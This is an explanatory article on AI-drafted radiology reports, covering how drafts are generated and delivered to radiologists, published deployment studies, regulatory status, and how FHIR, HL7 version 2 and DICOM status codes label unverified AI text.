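# AI Draft Reports in Radiology Worklists: Status, Visibility and Attribution

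## How a radiology report is made and what an AI draft is

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans, to find and follow disease. A radiologist, a doctor with specialist training in reading these images, writes a report interpreting them, and the doctor who requested the examination acts on it. Traditionally the radiologist writes the report from scratch. By 2026 some practices were using AI systems to write a draft before any radiologist had opened the images, which the radiologist then corrects and signs.

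### From order to signed report

A patient arrives in an emergency department with a fever and a cough, and the doctor suspects pneumonia. The doctor orders a chest X-ray in the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which treating clinicians place orders and read results. The order includes a short reason for the examination, so the radiologist knows what question to answer.

The order passes to the radiology information system (RIS), which tracks orders, examinations and the status of reports. Around this point the examination gets its accession number, the identifier that links the order, the images and the report. The radiographer, who takes the X-ray, reads the order, checks that the right patient is present, and selects the order on the X-ray machine, which then writes the accession number into the image files. Every later step depends on that number. A report with the wrong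 number is filed under another examination, and a report without one may not be filed under any examination.

The machine sends the images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays them. The emergency doctor can often view them there immediately and may start treatment based on them. The radiologist picks the next examination to read from a worklist, which is a filtered and ordered list of examinations. Each row typically shows the patient, the type of examination, its urgency and its waiting time. Filters determine which rows each radiologist sees, so an examination that no radiologist's filter includes stays unread.

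When the radiologist picks the chest X-ray, PACS shows the new images beside any earlier ones. The reporting system, the software in which the radiologist dictates, edits and signs, opens a report under the same accession number, usually an empty template. The radiologist reads the reason for the examination and the last report, studies the images, and dictates the findings, such as heart size and the state of the lungs. The radiologist then dictates the impression, a short summary that answers the clinical question and that busy doctors often read first.

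At sign-off, a named radiologist verifies the report and takes responsibility for it. This makes the report final, and the reporting system sends it to the RIS and the EHR, where the emergency doctor reads it. If the radiologist notices a mistake the next day, the correction goes into an addendum, which is text added to a report after it is final.

### What counts as an AI draft

An AI draft is report text that software has produced from images or findings and that no authorised person has yet verified. It replaces the empty template. DeepHealth (2026), the software arm of the American imaging chain RadNet, quotes a RadNet radiologist who says that when he opens a case, the findings, the measurements and a drafted report are already there. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, quotes Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of Cognita, a start-up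 that the large American practice Radiology Partners bought in 2025. He says radiologists go from dictating a whole report to checking and editing statements they did not write, and he concedes that the length of some reports makes this very hard to do well.

Radiologists have worked with other kinds of AI output for years, and many kinds include no report text. A triage flag, for example, only changes the order of reading. MedCognetics (2026) sells software that flags suspicious 3D mammograms for earlier review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it, meaning the agency found it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market and allowed its sale. The radiologist still starts from an empty report, but a flag can matter a good deal. SimonMed (2026), an outpatient imaging company, tracked more than 510,000 bone and joint X-rays from before and after it introduced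 AI reordering. It reports that the mean wait for a report on a fracture fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours. Waits for examinations without a fracture also shortened. Reordering alone cannot shorten everyone's wait, so something else probably improved over the same years.

Other software marks a finding on the image. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) covers a September clearance for one such product, which detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologist looks at the marked spot, decides whether the finding is real and writes it up. A mistaken mark takes a glance to dismiss and gives no information about the rest of the image.

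Every sentence in a draft makes a claim, including the many that call something normal. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that drafting software therefore has to be highly specific, meaning that it must rarely report a disease the patient does not have. Suppose, for example, that a model looks for 100 findings and wrongly reports each one in 1% of the patients who lack it. If the errors were independent, about 63% of healthy patients (1 − 0.99^100) would get a draft with at least one false finding.

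An impression generated from a radiologist's own dictation is easier to confuse with an AI draft, because software composes the sentences in both. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, the technology subsidiary of Radiology Partners, sells a reporting system that lets the radiologist describe findings in any order, then sorts them into sections and drafts the impression. The radiologist has already looked at the images and supplied the facts, and can check the summary against what he or she said a minute ago, whereas the only real check on a draft made from images is to read the images. The choices left in a dictation-based impression are mostly about emphasis and wording. Rad AI's *First Peer-Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI-Generated Impressions Demonstrates Radiologist Preference* (2026) describes a study of 200 cancer CT reports in which radiologists favoured concise impressions, while oncologists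 were more open to longer, explanatory ones.

Some products fit more than one of these categories. a2z-Drafter, from the American company a2z Radiology AI, produces a structured list of findings from a CT scan and assigns each finding a priority category. A hospital's worklist can use the priorities for triage, and its reporting system can turn the same list into draft text, so the sentences may come from a different program than the findings. DeepHealth's Reporting Pro brings findings from separate detection tools into a report and uses generative AI to draft the impression. In both cases, the text is an AI draft until an authorised person verifies it, whichever device category the software belongs to.

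That leaves the preliminary report. At night in a teaching hospital, a trainee radiologist may read the chest X-ray and issue an early report so that the emergency doctor can act, and a senior colleague reviews it in the morning. Such a report is provisional, like an AI draft, and it may turn out to be wrong. But a clinician has looked at the images and put a name to the text. Companies tend to blur this. Aidoc (2026), a maker of radiology AI, describes its drafting product First Read as generating "preliminary" report text, and the RadNet radiologist uses the same word. This is an unfortunate choice. An emergency doctor who has learned that "preliminary" means a trainee has looked could easily credit a machine's text with a reader it never had. (The formal status codes that travel between hospital systems have their own vocabulary, which does not settle the matter.)

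### How a model turns images into text

The systems that draft directly from images are typically vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text and produce text. In a common design, one part of the network divides the X-ray into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that encodes its appearance and its relation to the rest of the image. A further step converts these lists into the form a language model uses to represent words. Earlier images are processed the same way, while the reason for the examination and earlier reports enter as ordinary text. The language model receives all of this as one long sequence. It then generates the report a word or part of a word at a time, calculating at each step which continuations are probable given the sequence and the text so far. It learns these probabilities from past examinations paired with the reports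 radiologists wrote. The model that SimonMed tested was trained on more than 5 million such pairs for chest X-rays. Inputs vary by product. Harrison.ai, another developer, lists the current image, relevant prior images, the clinical history and prior reports in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

The extra inputs allow a draft to state that a shadow has grown since March, or to address the question of pneumonia directly. They can also mislead, since a request that mentions pneumonia may make sentences about pneumonia more probable. A sentence with no basis in the image reads as smoothly as one with a good basis. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and can still invent things, with large differences between models.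 Retraining can also change how a model performs. When SimonMed retrained its model on more than 150,000 of its own examinations, the share of lung nodules that the model detected rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, but false alarms also rose somewhat. Readers can therefore learn rather little about how a draft was produced from a record that gives only the product's name.

### How far use has gone

In the largest public count, Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports that Cognita's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026 (about 6.3 million X-rays and 1.7 million CT scans) and were drafting more than 37,000 a day. Over a year, that rate would cover about a quarter of the 55 million examinations that the Radiology Partners network reads annually. The drafting takes place under a research protocol. The figures are the company's own, and they count drafts sent to radiologists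 for review, whether or not the radiologists kept them.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies gives a second figure that is easily confused with the first. Radiologists now report more than 100,000 examinations a day on its reporting system, but that total includes reports that begin with ordinary dictation. On these figures, well under half of the reports can have started from a draft made from the images.

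Much of the appeal of AI drafts is speed. Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports average efficiency gains of more than 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays, comparing radiologists with their own earlier performance. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because it covers only radiologists who had read at least 50 drafted examinations, and many of the group's practices were changing their dictation software over much the same period. The company also had panels of radiologists assess findings without knowing whether they came from a draft or from the original report. Reviewers rated 91.2% of the chest X-ray drafts free of error, against 83.0% of the original reports. However, this was an internal study of a product the company hopes to sell, and it assessed the drafts before a radiologist had accepted or changed them.

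Use is spreading beyond one group. Palmer reported in June 2026 that Aidoc's customers were also using draft-writing software in research studies, and that the health system Hartford HealthCare planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Hartford's chief clinical innovation officer spoke of giving it to clinicians already comfortable with X-rays, which suggests that clinicians other than radiologists may also see the drafts.

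### Where the regulators stand

As of June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any tool that drafts reports from images, according to Palmer, and companies may not sell such a tool in the United States until the FDA authorises it. Clinical use takes place in studies that an institutional review board (a research ethics committee) has approved.

Several companies hold a breakthrough designation, which is easy to mistake for approval. Cognita's chest X-ray model received one in March 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc followed in June and Harrison.ai in late November. The FDA's voluntary *Breakthrough Devices Program* gives manufacturers more contact with the agency's experts and priority in review, but their devices must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness. By 30 June 2026 the agency had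 granted 1,320 designations and authorised 210 of the designated devices for marketing, but not Cognita's model or First Read. A designation can also cover much less than the product does. Aidoc's tool is meant to report on more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), but Aidoc states in a footnote that the designation covers four.

There is no public sign of a clearance since then. In November, Mosaic Clinical Technologies still labelled Cognita's models investigational and not for sale in the United States, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* carries a similar notice.

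Nobody has settled how to test software that drafts radiology reports. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million over 18 months to test whether a jury of several language models can assess AI-written reports across about a million patient examinations, with radiologists reviewing the important disagreements. Cognita also has its own product awaiting review. There is also a dispute about which models need authorisation. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation* describes a petition in which Mosaic argues that a model built and marketed for diagnostic imaging is a medical device even if the buyer retrains it before clinical use. A ruling in Mosaic's favour would close one route by which rivals could supply hospitals without clearance.

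Certification came sooner in Europe, where a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that a2z-Drafter had been certified under the EU Medical Device Regulation as a Class IIb device, a medium-to-high risk class. It therefore carries the CE mark, and companies may sell it in the European Union. It covers 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and the company says it tested each one separately against criteria set in advance. Blankemeier told Palmer that testing every possible finding would be infeasible. Both can be right, because a2z-Drafter covers a fixed list of findings, while free text could describe any number of them. In the United States, a2z Radiology AI (2026) has clearance for three triage devices but not for a2z-Drafter.

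Certification determines whether a company may sell the software. It does not ensure that the radiologist who needs the draft can see it, or that everyone who sees it can tell what it is and who wrote it. An emergency doctor could, for example, mistake it for a signed report. These problems arise in the systems that the chest X-ray passed through between order and sign-off.

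## How an AI draft reaches the radiologist

An AI model can finish a draft report on an emergency patient's chest X-ray before the patient leaves the X-ray room. The hospital then has to get the draft from the AI server to the radiologist's reporting screen. It can do this in several ways, and the method largely determines who can open the draft before sign-off and whether anyone notices when it fails to arrive.

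### Fields in a report template

A report template is an outline with headings and gaps. In PowerScribe, a reporting system from Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, an administrator can create custom fields, which are named gaps that the system fills with data from elsewhere. Microsoft's *Using fill in fields* gives measurements, radiation dose and AI findings as examples of this data.

The AI server analyses the chest X-ray and sends the draft text and the X-ray's accession number to the reporting system, which stores the text as a field value under that number. When the radiologist opens the X-ray and loads a template containing that field, the text appears in the report, ready to edit.

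Departments move plain measurements in much the same way. *Dexa Automation into Powerscribe Reports* (2025) describes a project that fed bone-density results into PowerScribe so nobody had to retype them. HOPPR (2026), a Chicago company, sells a program that writes findings from a practice's chosen AI models into each radiologist's existing PowerScribe templates.

This route does not change the worklist row, which still shows the examination as unread. The text enters the report only when a radiologist loads a template containing the field. Any radiologist who opens the report and has access to such a template can do this. According to Microsoft's *Report Editor screen elements*, the newer PowerScribe One also lists custom field values by accession number in a side pane.

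If no draft arrives, the field stays blank and the pane may be empty. A blank field looks the same whether the server has crashed or the model does not cover that type of examination. The data enter the field when the radiologist loads the template, so a draft that arrives a minute later may not appear until someone loads the template again.

Microsoft's *PowerScribe One AutoText best practices* describes a default template that typically appears automatically in every new report. If the AI draft is instead in a template that the radiologist has to select, it can arrive successfully and still go unseen.

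### The Northwestern deployment

Northwestern's 12-hospital academic health system used a selectable template of this kind, which *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. As each X-ray was completed, a server received the images and clinical data from the EHR. The model used the current images, the reason for the examination, the type of procedure and one earlier examination. It also received the interpreting radiologist's name, presumably so that the wording would suit that person.

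The model produced a draft in a median of 3 seconds. The text went into custom fields in a PowerScribe template that a limited group of radiologists could select, as the hospitals introduced the system by site and section. For every draft, including those nobody opened, the server logged the text, whether a radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. The team could compare each draft with the final report to measure the editing.

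The study covers November 2023 to April 2024. Huang and colleagues included radiologists who had used drafts for at least 10 examinations without a trainee's help. They compared 11,980 drafted examinations, 82% of them of the chest, with an equal number that the same radiologists had read shortly before they first used the model. Mean documentation time was 159.8 seconds with a draft and 189.2 seconds without, a saving of 15.5%. That percentage is half of what Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports for X-rays. The estimate is also fairly uncertain, as the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds within the margin of error. A control group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department probably doesn't explain the saving.

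The radiologists edited the drafts heavily. The median word error rate, which is the number of words a radiologist replaced, added or deleted divided by the number of words in the draft, was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. This rate is a weak measure of medical accuracy, because deleting the "no" from "no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall) counts as one word, while rephrasing a correct sentence to taste may count as ten.

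Quality did not appear to decline, as radiologists issued addenda to correct errors in 17 of the drafted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. But addenda are so rare that this comparison could easily miss a real change. Even an increase from 16 to 24 would not have been statistically significant. Addenda also don't capture errors that nobody noticed.

The peer review is better evidence. Radiologists rated 800 reports, half of them written from AI drafts, without knowing who wrote each report or whether a draft was used. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or wording. But they agreed unanimously on accuracy in only 61% of cases, and with ratings this inconsistent, a small decline could have gone undetected.

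The main weakness is the lack of random assignment. Radiologists chose when to load the template, so the drafted set may lean towards films on which the draft looked useful. Each radiologist's earlier work is a sensible comparison, but it consists of different patients, and no second reading of the films established what each report should have contained. The data are also old for this field. The model had about 211 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns), while the Chinese system described below, which was built to be small, has a billion. A newer model might save more time, but it might also write errors that are harder to spot.

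Northwestern also tested the drafts as a way to find unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. For 11 weeks, software searched the drafts without showing alerts to clinicians. It flagged 78 of 97,651 examinations, typically within 24 seconds of completion, and caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria. In six other flagged cases, the radiologist called the clinical team but the case did not meet the criteria. The software had flagged these six because the patient's location and earlier reports reached the EHR only after it ran.

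### Text already in the report editor

The radiologist does not need to choose a special template if the software writes directly into the report. Microsoft's *Workflow Integrations* describes two ways to do this with its Precision Imaging Network, a service that runs AI tools and passes their results to PowerScribe.

In direct insertion, the radiologist opens the examination and sees an alert that AI results are available, with the text already under the appropriate headings. The inserted text behaves like ordinary report text. In the other version, the radiologist sees the findings one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Only accepted findings enter the report. This takes more clicks but requires a decision about every finding, whereas directly inserted text stays unless the radiologist removes it.

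The results stay in the AI service or the reporting system until the radiologist opens the examination, when they become part of the report. If the radiologist saves an unfinished report, it goes into their drafts queue. Colleagues' access depends on local settings. For example, Microsoft's *Route workflow* allows senior radiologists to open trainees' drafts if the site has configured this, and only senior staff can sign. These arrangements rely on each draft having a human author, so a site that stores AI drafts before anyone opens them has to decide whose queue they belong in.

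The worklist row may show a badge or a higher priority if the AI detects something critical. Most drafts contain nothing critical, so an unmarked row may well have a draft. Status icons can also mislead. Intelerad's *Understanding the Reporting Worklist Module Interface* describes a patient-history panel that uses the same icon for orders another radiologist has saved as a draft and orders another radiologist is reading. If AI software saved its drafts the same way, radiologists might leave the examination alone, thinking a colleague was handling it.

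When no draft arrives, the radiologist gets no alert and starts from the usual template. A radiologist who has drafts for most examinations may notice that one is missing, but one who has them only occasionally probably will not.

### Reporting inside the AI platform at Changi

Some AI platforms have their own worklist and report editor, so the radiologist has to go to the platform to work on the draft. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one such platform, Augmento, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in the hospital's PACS, in order of arrival. Four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays in Augmento, which put the most urgent first.

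Augmento displayed each suspected abnormality as a tag, with a probability and a coloured map of the suspicious area. The model looked for ten findings. The radiologist accepted or rejected each tag, and the platform put the accepted findings into an editable structured report. The draft was therefore stored in the platform, and the platform's worklist showed the urgency the AI had assigned.

The median time from opening an X-ray to finalising its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds. These savings are far larger than Northwestern's, at least partly because of the study's design. The radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the second time, they had to use the drafting tool, and the two sessions always came in the same order. The unaided times also appear to be in whole minutes, which would make the size of the savings imprecise.

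Mean turnaround, counted from the start of a reporting session to the final report, fell from 876 minutes (14.6 hours) to 82, but this drop is harder to interpret. Eight radiologists sharing the films evenly and spending two minutes on each would have finished in under four and a half hours, so much of the original 14.6 hours must have gone on something other than reading these films. Sridharan and colleagues warn that the measure is not the same as a patient's wait, and that they cannot separate the effect of reordering from the effect of drafting. Reordering clearly had some effect, since the median for critical films fell to 19 minutes, compared with 64 for normal ones, whereas urgency had made no significant difference before.

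Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists were actively checking the AI's findings. The removals also mean that the software suggested at least one finding that the radiologist rejected in nearly half of cases.

The study excluded films that the platform could not process, such as side views, and readings interrupted by a system failure. Its results therefore apply only to cases where delivery worked. A department that read only from the AI platform's list would need another way to find films missing from that list.

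### A structured object in the PACS

An AI system can also send its output to the PACS as a file stored with the images. PACS files follow DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images. One DICOM format, the structured report, holds coded findings and measurements. Despite its name, it is not the report that the radiologist signs.

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) is an organisation that specifies how hospital systems should use existing standards together. Its *AI Results* profile sets out how to encode and transfer AI output and what a viewer must be able to display. The AI software creates a file, the archive stores it, and the viewer shows it with the images. The file carries the patient and examination identifiers, which helps keep it with the right X-ray.

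What the radiologist sees depends heavily on the viewer. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that not all PACS viewers support structured reports from AI, and that some systems use a picture of the result instead. A radiologist can read the text in a picture but cannot edit it or move it directly into the report. Some products create both a structured report and a picture, including the chest X-ray software that Siemens Healthineers (2023) documents. That software relies on other programs to send them, so a fault in those programs could keep the results from reaching the archive even if the analysis succeeded.

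Getting the findings into the signed report takes a further step. The integration software company Lyniate offers a program that extracts measurements from a structured report and sends them to PowerScribe's template fields using HL7, a family of standards for exchanging orders and results between hospital systems. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) describes a more standardised workflow that combines IHE's profile for AI results with others for assessing those results and connecting the reporting applications.

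A hospital can also choose to keep the AI report separate from the signed report. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a test of this approach with heart ultrasound, in which software compares the two reports for important disagreements.

A file can reach the PACS without changing the worklist row. Anyone with access to the images and a suitable viewer may be able to open the file, possibly including the emergency doctor who looks at the X-ray before the radiologist does. If the file never arrives, few people would think to check whether the examination is missing an item.

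### A result message to the RIS or EHR

The draft can instead be sent as a result message, like a laboratory value. Microsoft's *AI Results Manager* describes software that connects cloud AI tools with PowerScribe, worklists and other systems that accept HL7 messages. The sending system would put the draft's text, the accession number and a status code into the message, and the RIS or EHR would file it under the order.

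This route places the draft closest to the treating clinician. Depending on the status code and local settings, the emergency doctor might open the text before a radiologist has looked at the image. If the worklist takes its status from the RIS, the row could also change as though someone had reported the examination. If no message arrives, the order shows no result, like any other unread examination.

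Hospitals already send human-written reports to other systems before they are signed. Microsoft's *Dictate, edit, and sign a report* describes a Prelim button that sends a non-final version to the EHR and queues the report for later signature. If the report contained unchecked AI text, the button would send that too. Nuance's *Explorer Window Voice Commands* describes a command in an older version of PowerScribe that let trainees send a draft to the RIS while keeping the report in their own draft queue. The RIS and PowerScribe could then hold the same text and treat it differently.

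### Copying from another computer

The simplest route needs almost no integration. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues describe a trial at three Chinese hospitals in which the AI system, Janus-Pro-CXR, ran on a separate computer. That computer received the X-ray and a short patient history over the local network and returned a draft to the radiologist's workstation. The radiologist then copied and pasted the draft into the reporting software. The whole process took about three seconds.

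The draft stays in the AI program until the radiologist copies it into the reporting system. Until then, the ordinary worklist has no connection to it, and anyone who can use the program can presumably open it.

The trial randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without AI drafts. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before release. The juniors took an average of 120.6 seconds with a draft and 147.6 seconds without one, a reduction of 18.3%. Expert reviewers rated the quality of the assisted reports slightly higher, at 4.36 out of 5 compared with 4.12. In 54.3% of cases, at least three of the five experts preferred the assisted report.

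Random assignment makes this a stronger design than Northwestern's, but 20 radiologists is a small number. The statistical comparison treats the patients as the unit, so a few naturally quick readers in one group could account for part of the difference. The main trial also left out patients with earlier chest X-rays, for whom comparison takes time and a draft can go wrong in other ways. (A preprint from 2025, *From Bench to Bedside*, gives slightly different figures and another trial registration number.)

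Radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, and those without in 36.1%, a difference that deserves more attention than the seconds saved. Both groups read the same X-rays, so differences between patients cannot explain it. The drafts may have given junior radiologists the confidence to make definite diagnoses, as Bai and colleagues suggest, or led them to diagnose pneumonia in patients who did not have it. The trial had no independent test to determine which happened.

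### Keeping the draft with its examination

Copying and pasting is clearly the route most likely to put a draft with the wrong examination. The pasted text carries no accession number, so a radiologist who switches patients between copying and pasting can put a plausible report under the wrong name. Template fields, inserted text and result messages all rely on the accession number, while a PACS file carries its own identifiers.

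A correct accession number is not always enough to place a draft. PowerScribe One allows a radiologist to link several accession numbers, for example when a patient has X-rays of the chest and the wrist. One report may then have two drafts, and someone has to put each in the right place. The PACS and the reporting system must also have the same patient open. Imaging Technology News (2019) covered an early Nuance product that synchronised PowerScribe with the PACS and EHR in real time.

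Copying does better at revealing a missing draft, because a radiologist who goes to fetch one will notice that there is none. A blank template field also helps, but only if the radiologist knows that a draft was due. The other routes mostly alert the radiologist when a draft arrives, and people are bad at noticing that an alert never came.

A missing draft often does little harm, because the radiologist dictates the report and loses perhaps half a minute. A missing result does more harm when the software returns only a list of abnormalities, because an empty list could mean either a normal scan or no analysis at all. A hospital with a log like Northwestern's could find such failures by comparing the examinations it has completed with the drafts the server has produced and the drafts that reached the reporting system. The comparison would help a radiologist who already has the X-ray open only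 if the result appeared on the screen.

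## What draft, preliminary and final mean in the standards

When an AI draft is sent from the program that wrote it to another system, it normally carries a status, a code that shows how far the report has progressed. The hospital can configure its EHR so that this code determines whether a treating doctor may open the text and what label appears above it. Three standards include status codes for radiology reports, but they define "preliminary" differently.

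HL7 version 2 is the format of the result messages that go to the RIS and EHR. IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a draft specification for encoding radiology reports, describes these messages as still a very common way to distribute reports in the early 2020s. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a newer standard, also from HL7 International. It divides the health record into separate units of data, including the DiagnosticReport, which holds a report. The third standard, DICOM, includes structured reports, which are files stored alongside the images in the PACS. Departments mostly use them for measurements, radiation dose and computer-detected findings, partly because systems outside radiology could not display them.

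IHE considers a mixture of FHIR and version 2 inevitable, so a report's status will often pass through translation software before a doctor sees it.

### FHIR

HL7's *DiagnosticReportStatus* (2025) has four codes for a report that is not yet final. "Registered" means that the report exists in the system but has no content. "Partial" covers any early report whose data may be incomplete or unverified, and it includes two narrower codes, "preliminary" and "modified". The full definition of "preliminary" is "Verified early results are available, but not all results are final." "Modified" means that someone changed the report after issuing it but before it became final.

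"Final" means that the report is complete and an authorised person has verified it. "Amended" covers any later change and has two narrower codes: "corrected" for fixing an error, and "appended" for adding content without changing what was already there.

The right code for an AI draft that nobody has verified is "partial", whose definition allows unverified data. "Preliminary" would imply that someone had verified the draft. "Partial" is still a rather loose fit, since an AI draft may have text under every heading, and the same code covers a report that a radiologist has only half finished. The two codes are easy to confuse because "preliminary" can describe anything that isn't final yet in ordinary hospital speech, and HL7 lists the word among the examples in its definition of "partial", apparently in that everyday sense.

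It is not entirely clear what counts as verification, because the definition of "final" specifies an authorised person but the definition of "preliminary" doesn't specify who must do the verifying. A trainee who has read the images and signed an early report has verified it in a reasonable sense, so a hospital can defend sending that report as "preliminary". It would be a poor reading of the definition to count an automated check of a software company's draft, though the company might argue for it. The doctor who sees the word "preliminary" wants to know whether a clinician has looked.

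Many systems lack the "modified" code, which might seem useful when a radiologist has started to correct an AI draft that other systems have already received. HL7's *DiagnosticReportStatus* (2019), part of FHIR release 4, lists ten codes, and "modified" is not among them. Release 4B and the ballot draft of release 5 don't include it either, but the published release 5 and the draft of release 6 do. IHE's draft specification requires systems that follow it to support release 4 and makes the later releases optional, so a sender can't count on the receiver recognising "modified". The code also wouldn't show whether anyone had verified the changed text.

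HL7's *DiagnosticReportStatus* (2026), a working version of release 6, assigns each status code to a broader category and puts "partial", "preliminary" and "modified" together under "draft". Software that reads only the category can't distinguish a trainee's verified report from text that no one has read, even if both are coded correctly.

### HL7 version 2

A version 2 message consists of lines of text with numbered fields. The OBR line describes the report as a whole, and its 25th field, OBR-25, gives the report's status. The OBX lines hold the content, such as the report text or a single finding, and each has its own status in OBX-11.

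HL7 lists 13 codes for OBR-25, of which four matter most here:

- R means that the system has stored results that nobody has verified yet.
- P means that a verified early result is available.
- F means that the results are final and verified.
- C means that someone has corrected a final result.

R describes an AI draft more exactly than any FHIR code does. P has the same trap as FHIR's "preliminary".

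These four letters have broadly the same meanings in OBX-11, for which HL7 lists 15 codes. HL7 defines P there only as "Preliminary results", without mentioning verification. Other letters have different meanings in the two fields. In OBR-25, A means that some of the results are available, while in OBX-11 it means that someone has amended the result. A programmer who copies the letter from one field to the other can therefore send a false status.

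OBX-11 also has the code U, which changes a result from preliminary to final without resending the text. HL7 gives radiology as the example. This saves work when the final report is identical to the preliminary one, but it could be dangerous with AI drafts. If a radiologist edited the draft and the reporting system then sent only a U, the EHR would show the unedited draft as the final report.

IHE (2019) removes some of these choices in its Results Distribution profile, which specifies how hospitals should send finished imaging reports in version 2 messages. The profile permits only R, F and C in OBR-25, and the OBX line that holds the report must have the same code. It excludes P because laboratories use that code for early results that are good enough to guide treatment, such as those released while a culture is still growing. IHE acknowledges that people commonly call unverified imaging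 results "preliminary", but it has systems send them as R.

An AI draft sent under this profile would get the correct code, but a trainee's report awaiting a senior colleague's review would get the same one, because the profile treats both as unverified. The status alone would not show whether a clinician had looked at the images.

Other parts of the profile fit AI drafts badly. The required field OBR-32 names the radiologist responsible for the content, but an unread draft has none. The sender must either break the profile by leaving the field empty or, worse, enter a radiologist who hasn't seen the images.

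The profile has a more serious gap in its optional part on reports in HL7's Clinical Document Architecture, a format for complete documents. The sender sets the status to C if the document replaces an earlier one and to F if it has no earlier version. No rule sets it to R. IHE presumably expected only signed reports in this format, but software that sent AI drafts this way would label every new draft final.

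### DICOM

DICOM's *SR Document General Module* (2026) defines three flags for the status of a structured report, each for a different aspect, rather than a single status code.

The Completion Flag (PARTIAL or COMPLETE) shows whether all the content is present. The Verification Flag (UNVERIFIED or VERIFIED) shows whether an accountable person has attested to the content. The Preliminary Flag (PRELIMINARY or FINAL) shows whether the document is an early report or the definitive one. Every structured report must have the first two flags, but the Preliminary Flag is optional.

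A report marked COMPLETE may still be unverified. DICOM's *Completion Flag* (2022) lets each manufacturer set its own criteria, which it must publish in the product's conformance statement, the document that describes how a product implements the standard. One product might mark a report COMPLETE when an authorised user ticks a box, another when the user has filled in every field on a screen, and another only after verification. An AI company could reasonably mark a draft COMPLETE as soon as its model has written something under each heading.

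A VERIFIED document must be COMPLETE and must also name at least one person who is authorised to verify documents of that type and accepts responsibility for the content. The file also records that person's organisation and the date and time of verification. DICOM lets a device be the author of a report, but only a person can verify it.

Three flags with two values each give eight combinations, but VERIFIED requires COMPLETE, which rules out two. A finished AI draft would normally be COMPLETE, UNVERIFIED and PRELIMINARY. A radiologist's report could be COMPLETE, VERIFIED and PRELIMINARY if a laboratory result was still pending.

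DICOM also permits a report to be both UNVERIFIED and FINAL. This could describe a finished report awaiting signature, but AI software could also write this combination by mistake. A viewer that displayed only the Preliminary Flag would then label text that nobody had checked as "final".

In DICOM, PRELIMINARY describes a report that precedes the final one and may be incomplete, and nobody needs to have verified it, whereas "preliminary" in FHIR implies verification. An AI draft can therefore be PRELIMINARY in the PACS but should become "partial" in FHIR. Software that copies the word across indicates that the draft was verified, even though the original file contains no such indication.

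An archive may hold several versions of a report. DICOM describes how to find the "prevailing final version", which is the one with the most recent verification time among those marked both VERIFIED and FINAL. Suppose the archive receives an AI draft at 9:00 on Monday, a signed report at 11:00, and a corrected report at 10:00 on Tuesday. At 10:30, someone reruns the AI software and the archive stores a new draft. The corrected report is still the prevailing final version because no one has verified the new draft, so a viewer that opened the newest file would show the wrong version.

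But the rule depends on the Preliminary Flag, which manufacturers may leave out. A signed report without the flag does not strictly qualify as the prevailing final version, so the viewer's manufacturer has to decide what to do with it.

### Translating between the standards

The table below gives the closest match in each standard for four kinds of report. The version 2 codes apply to OBR-25 and to the OBX line that contains the report.

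| Report | FHIR | HL7 version 2 | DICOM flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed AI draft | "partial" (**no code specific to AI drafts**) | R (**no code specific to AI drafts**) | PARTIAL or COMPLETE, UNVERIFIED, PRELIMINARY (**no flag specific to AI drafts**) |
| Trainee's report awaiting review | "preliminary" if the hospital counts the trainee's check as verification, otherwise "partial" | R under IHE's profile. Outside it, P if the trainee's check counts as verification | COMPLETE, PRELIMINARY, and UNVERIFIED unless the trainee is authorised to verify reports |
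| Signed report | "final" | F | COMPLETE, VERIFIED, FINAL |
| Corrected report | "corrected" | C | COMPLETE, VERIFIED, FINAL, with a reference to the earlier version (**no flag for a correction**) |

The status of a signed report is easy to translate between standards, and most of the difficulties are in the first two rows of the table. None of the standards has a status specifically for AI drafts. They also don't distinguish between finer states, such as an unopened draft and one that a radiologist is halfway through editing.

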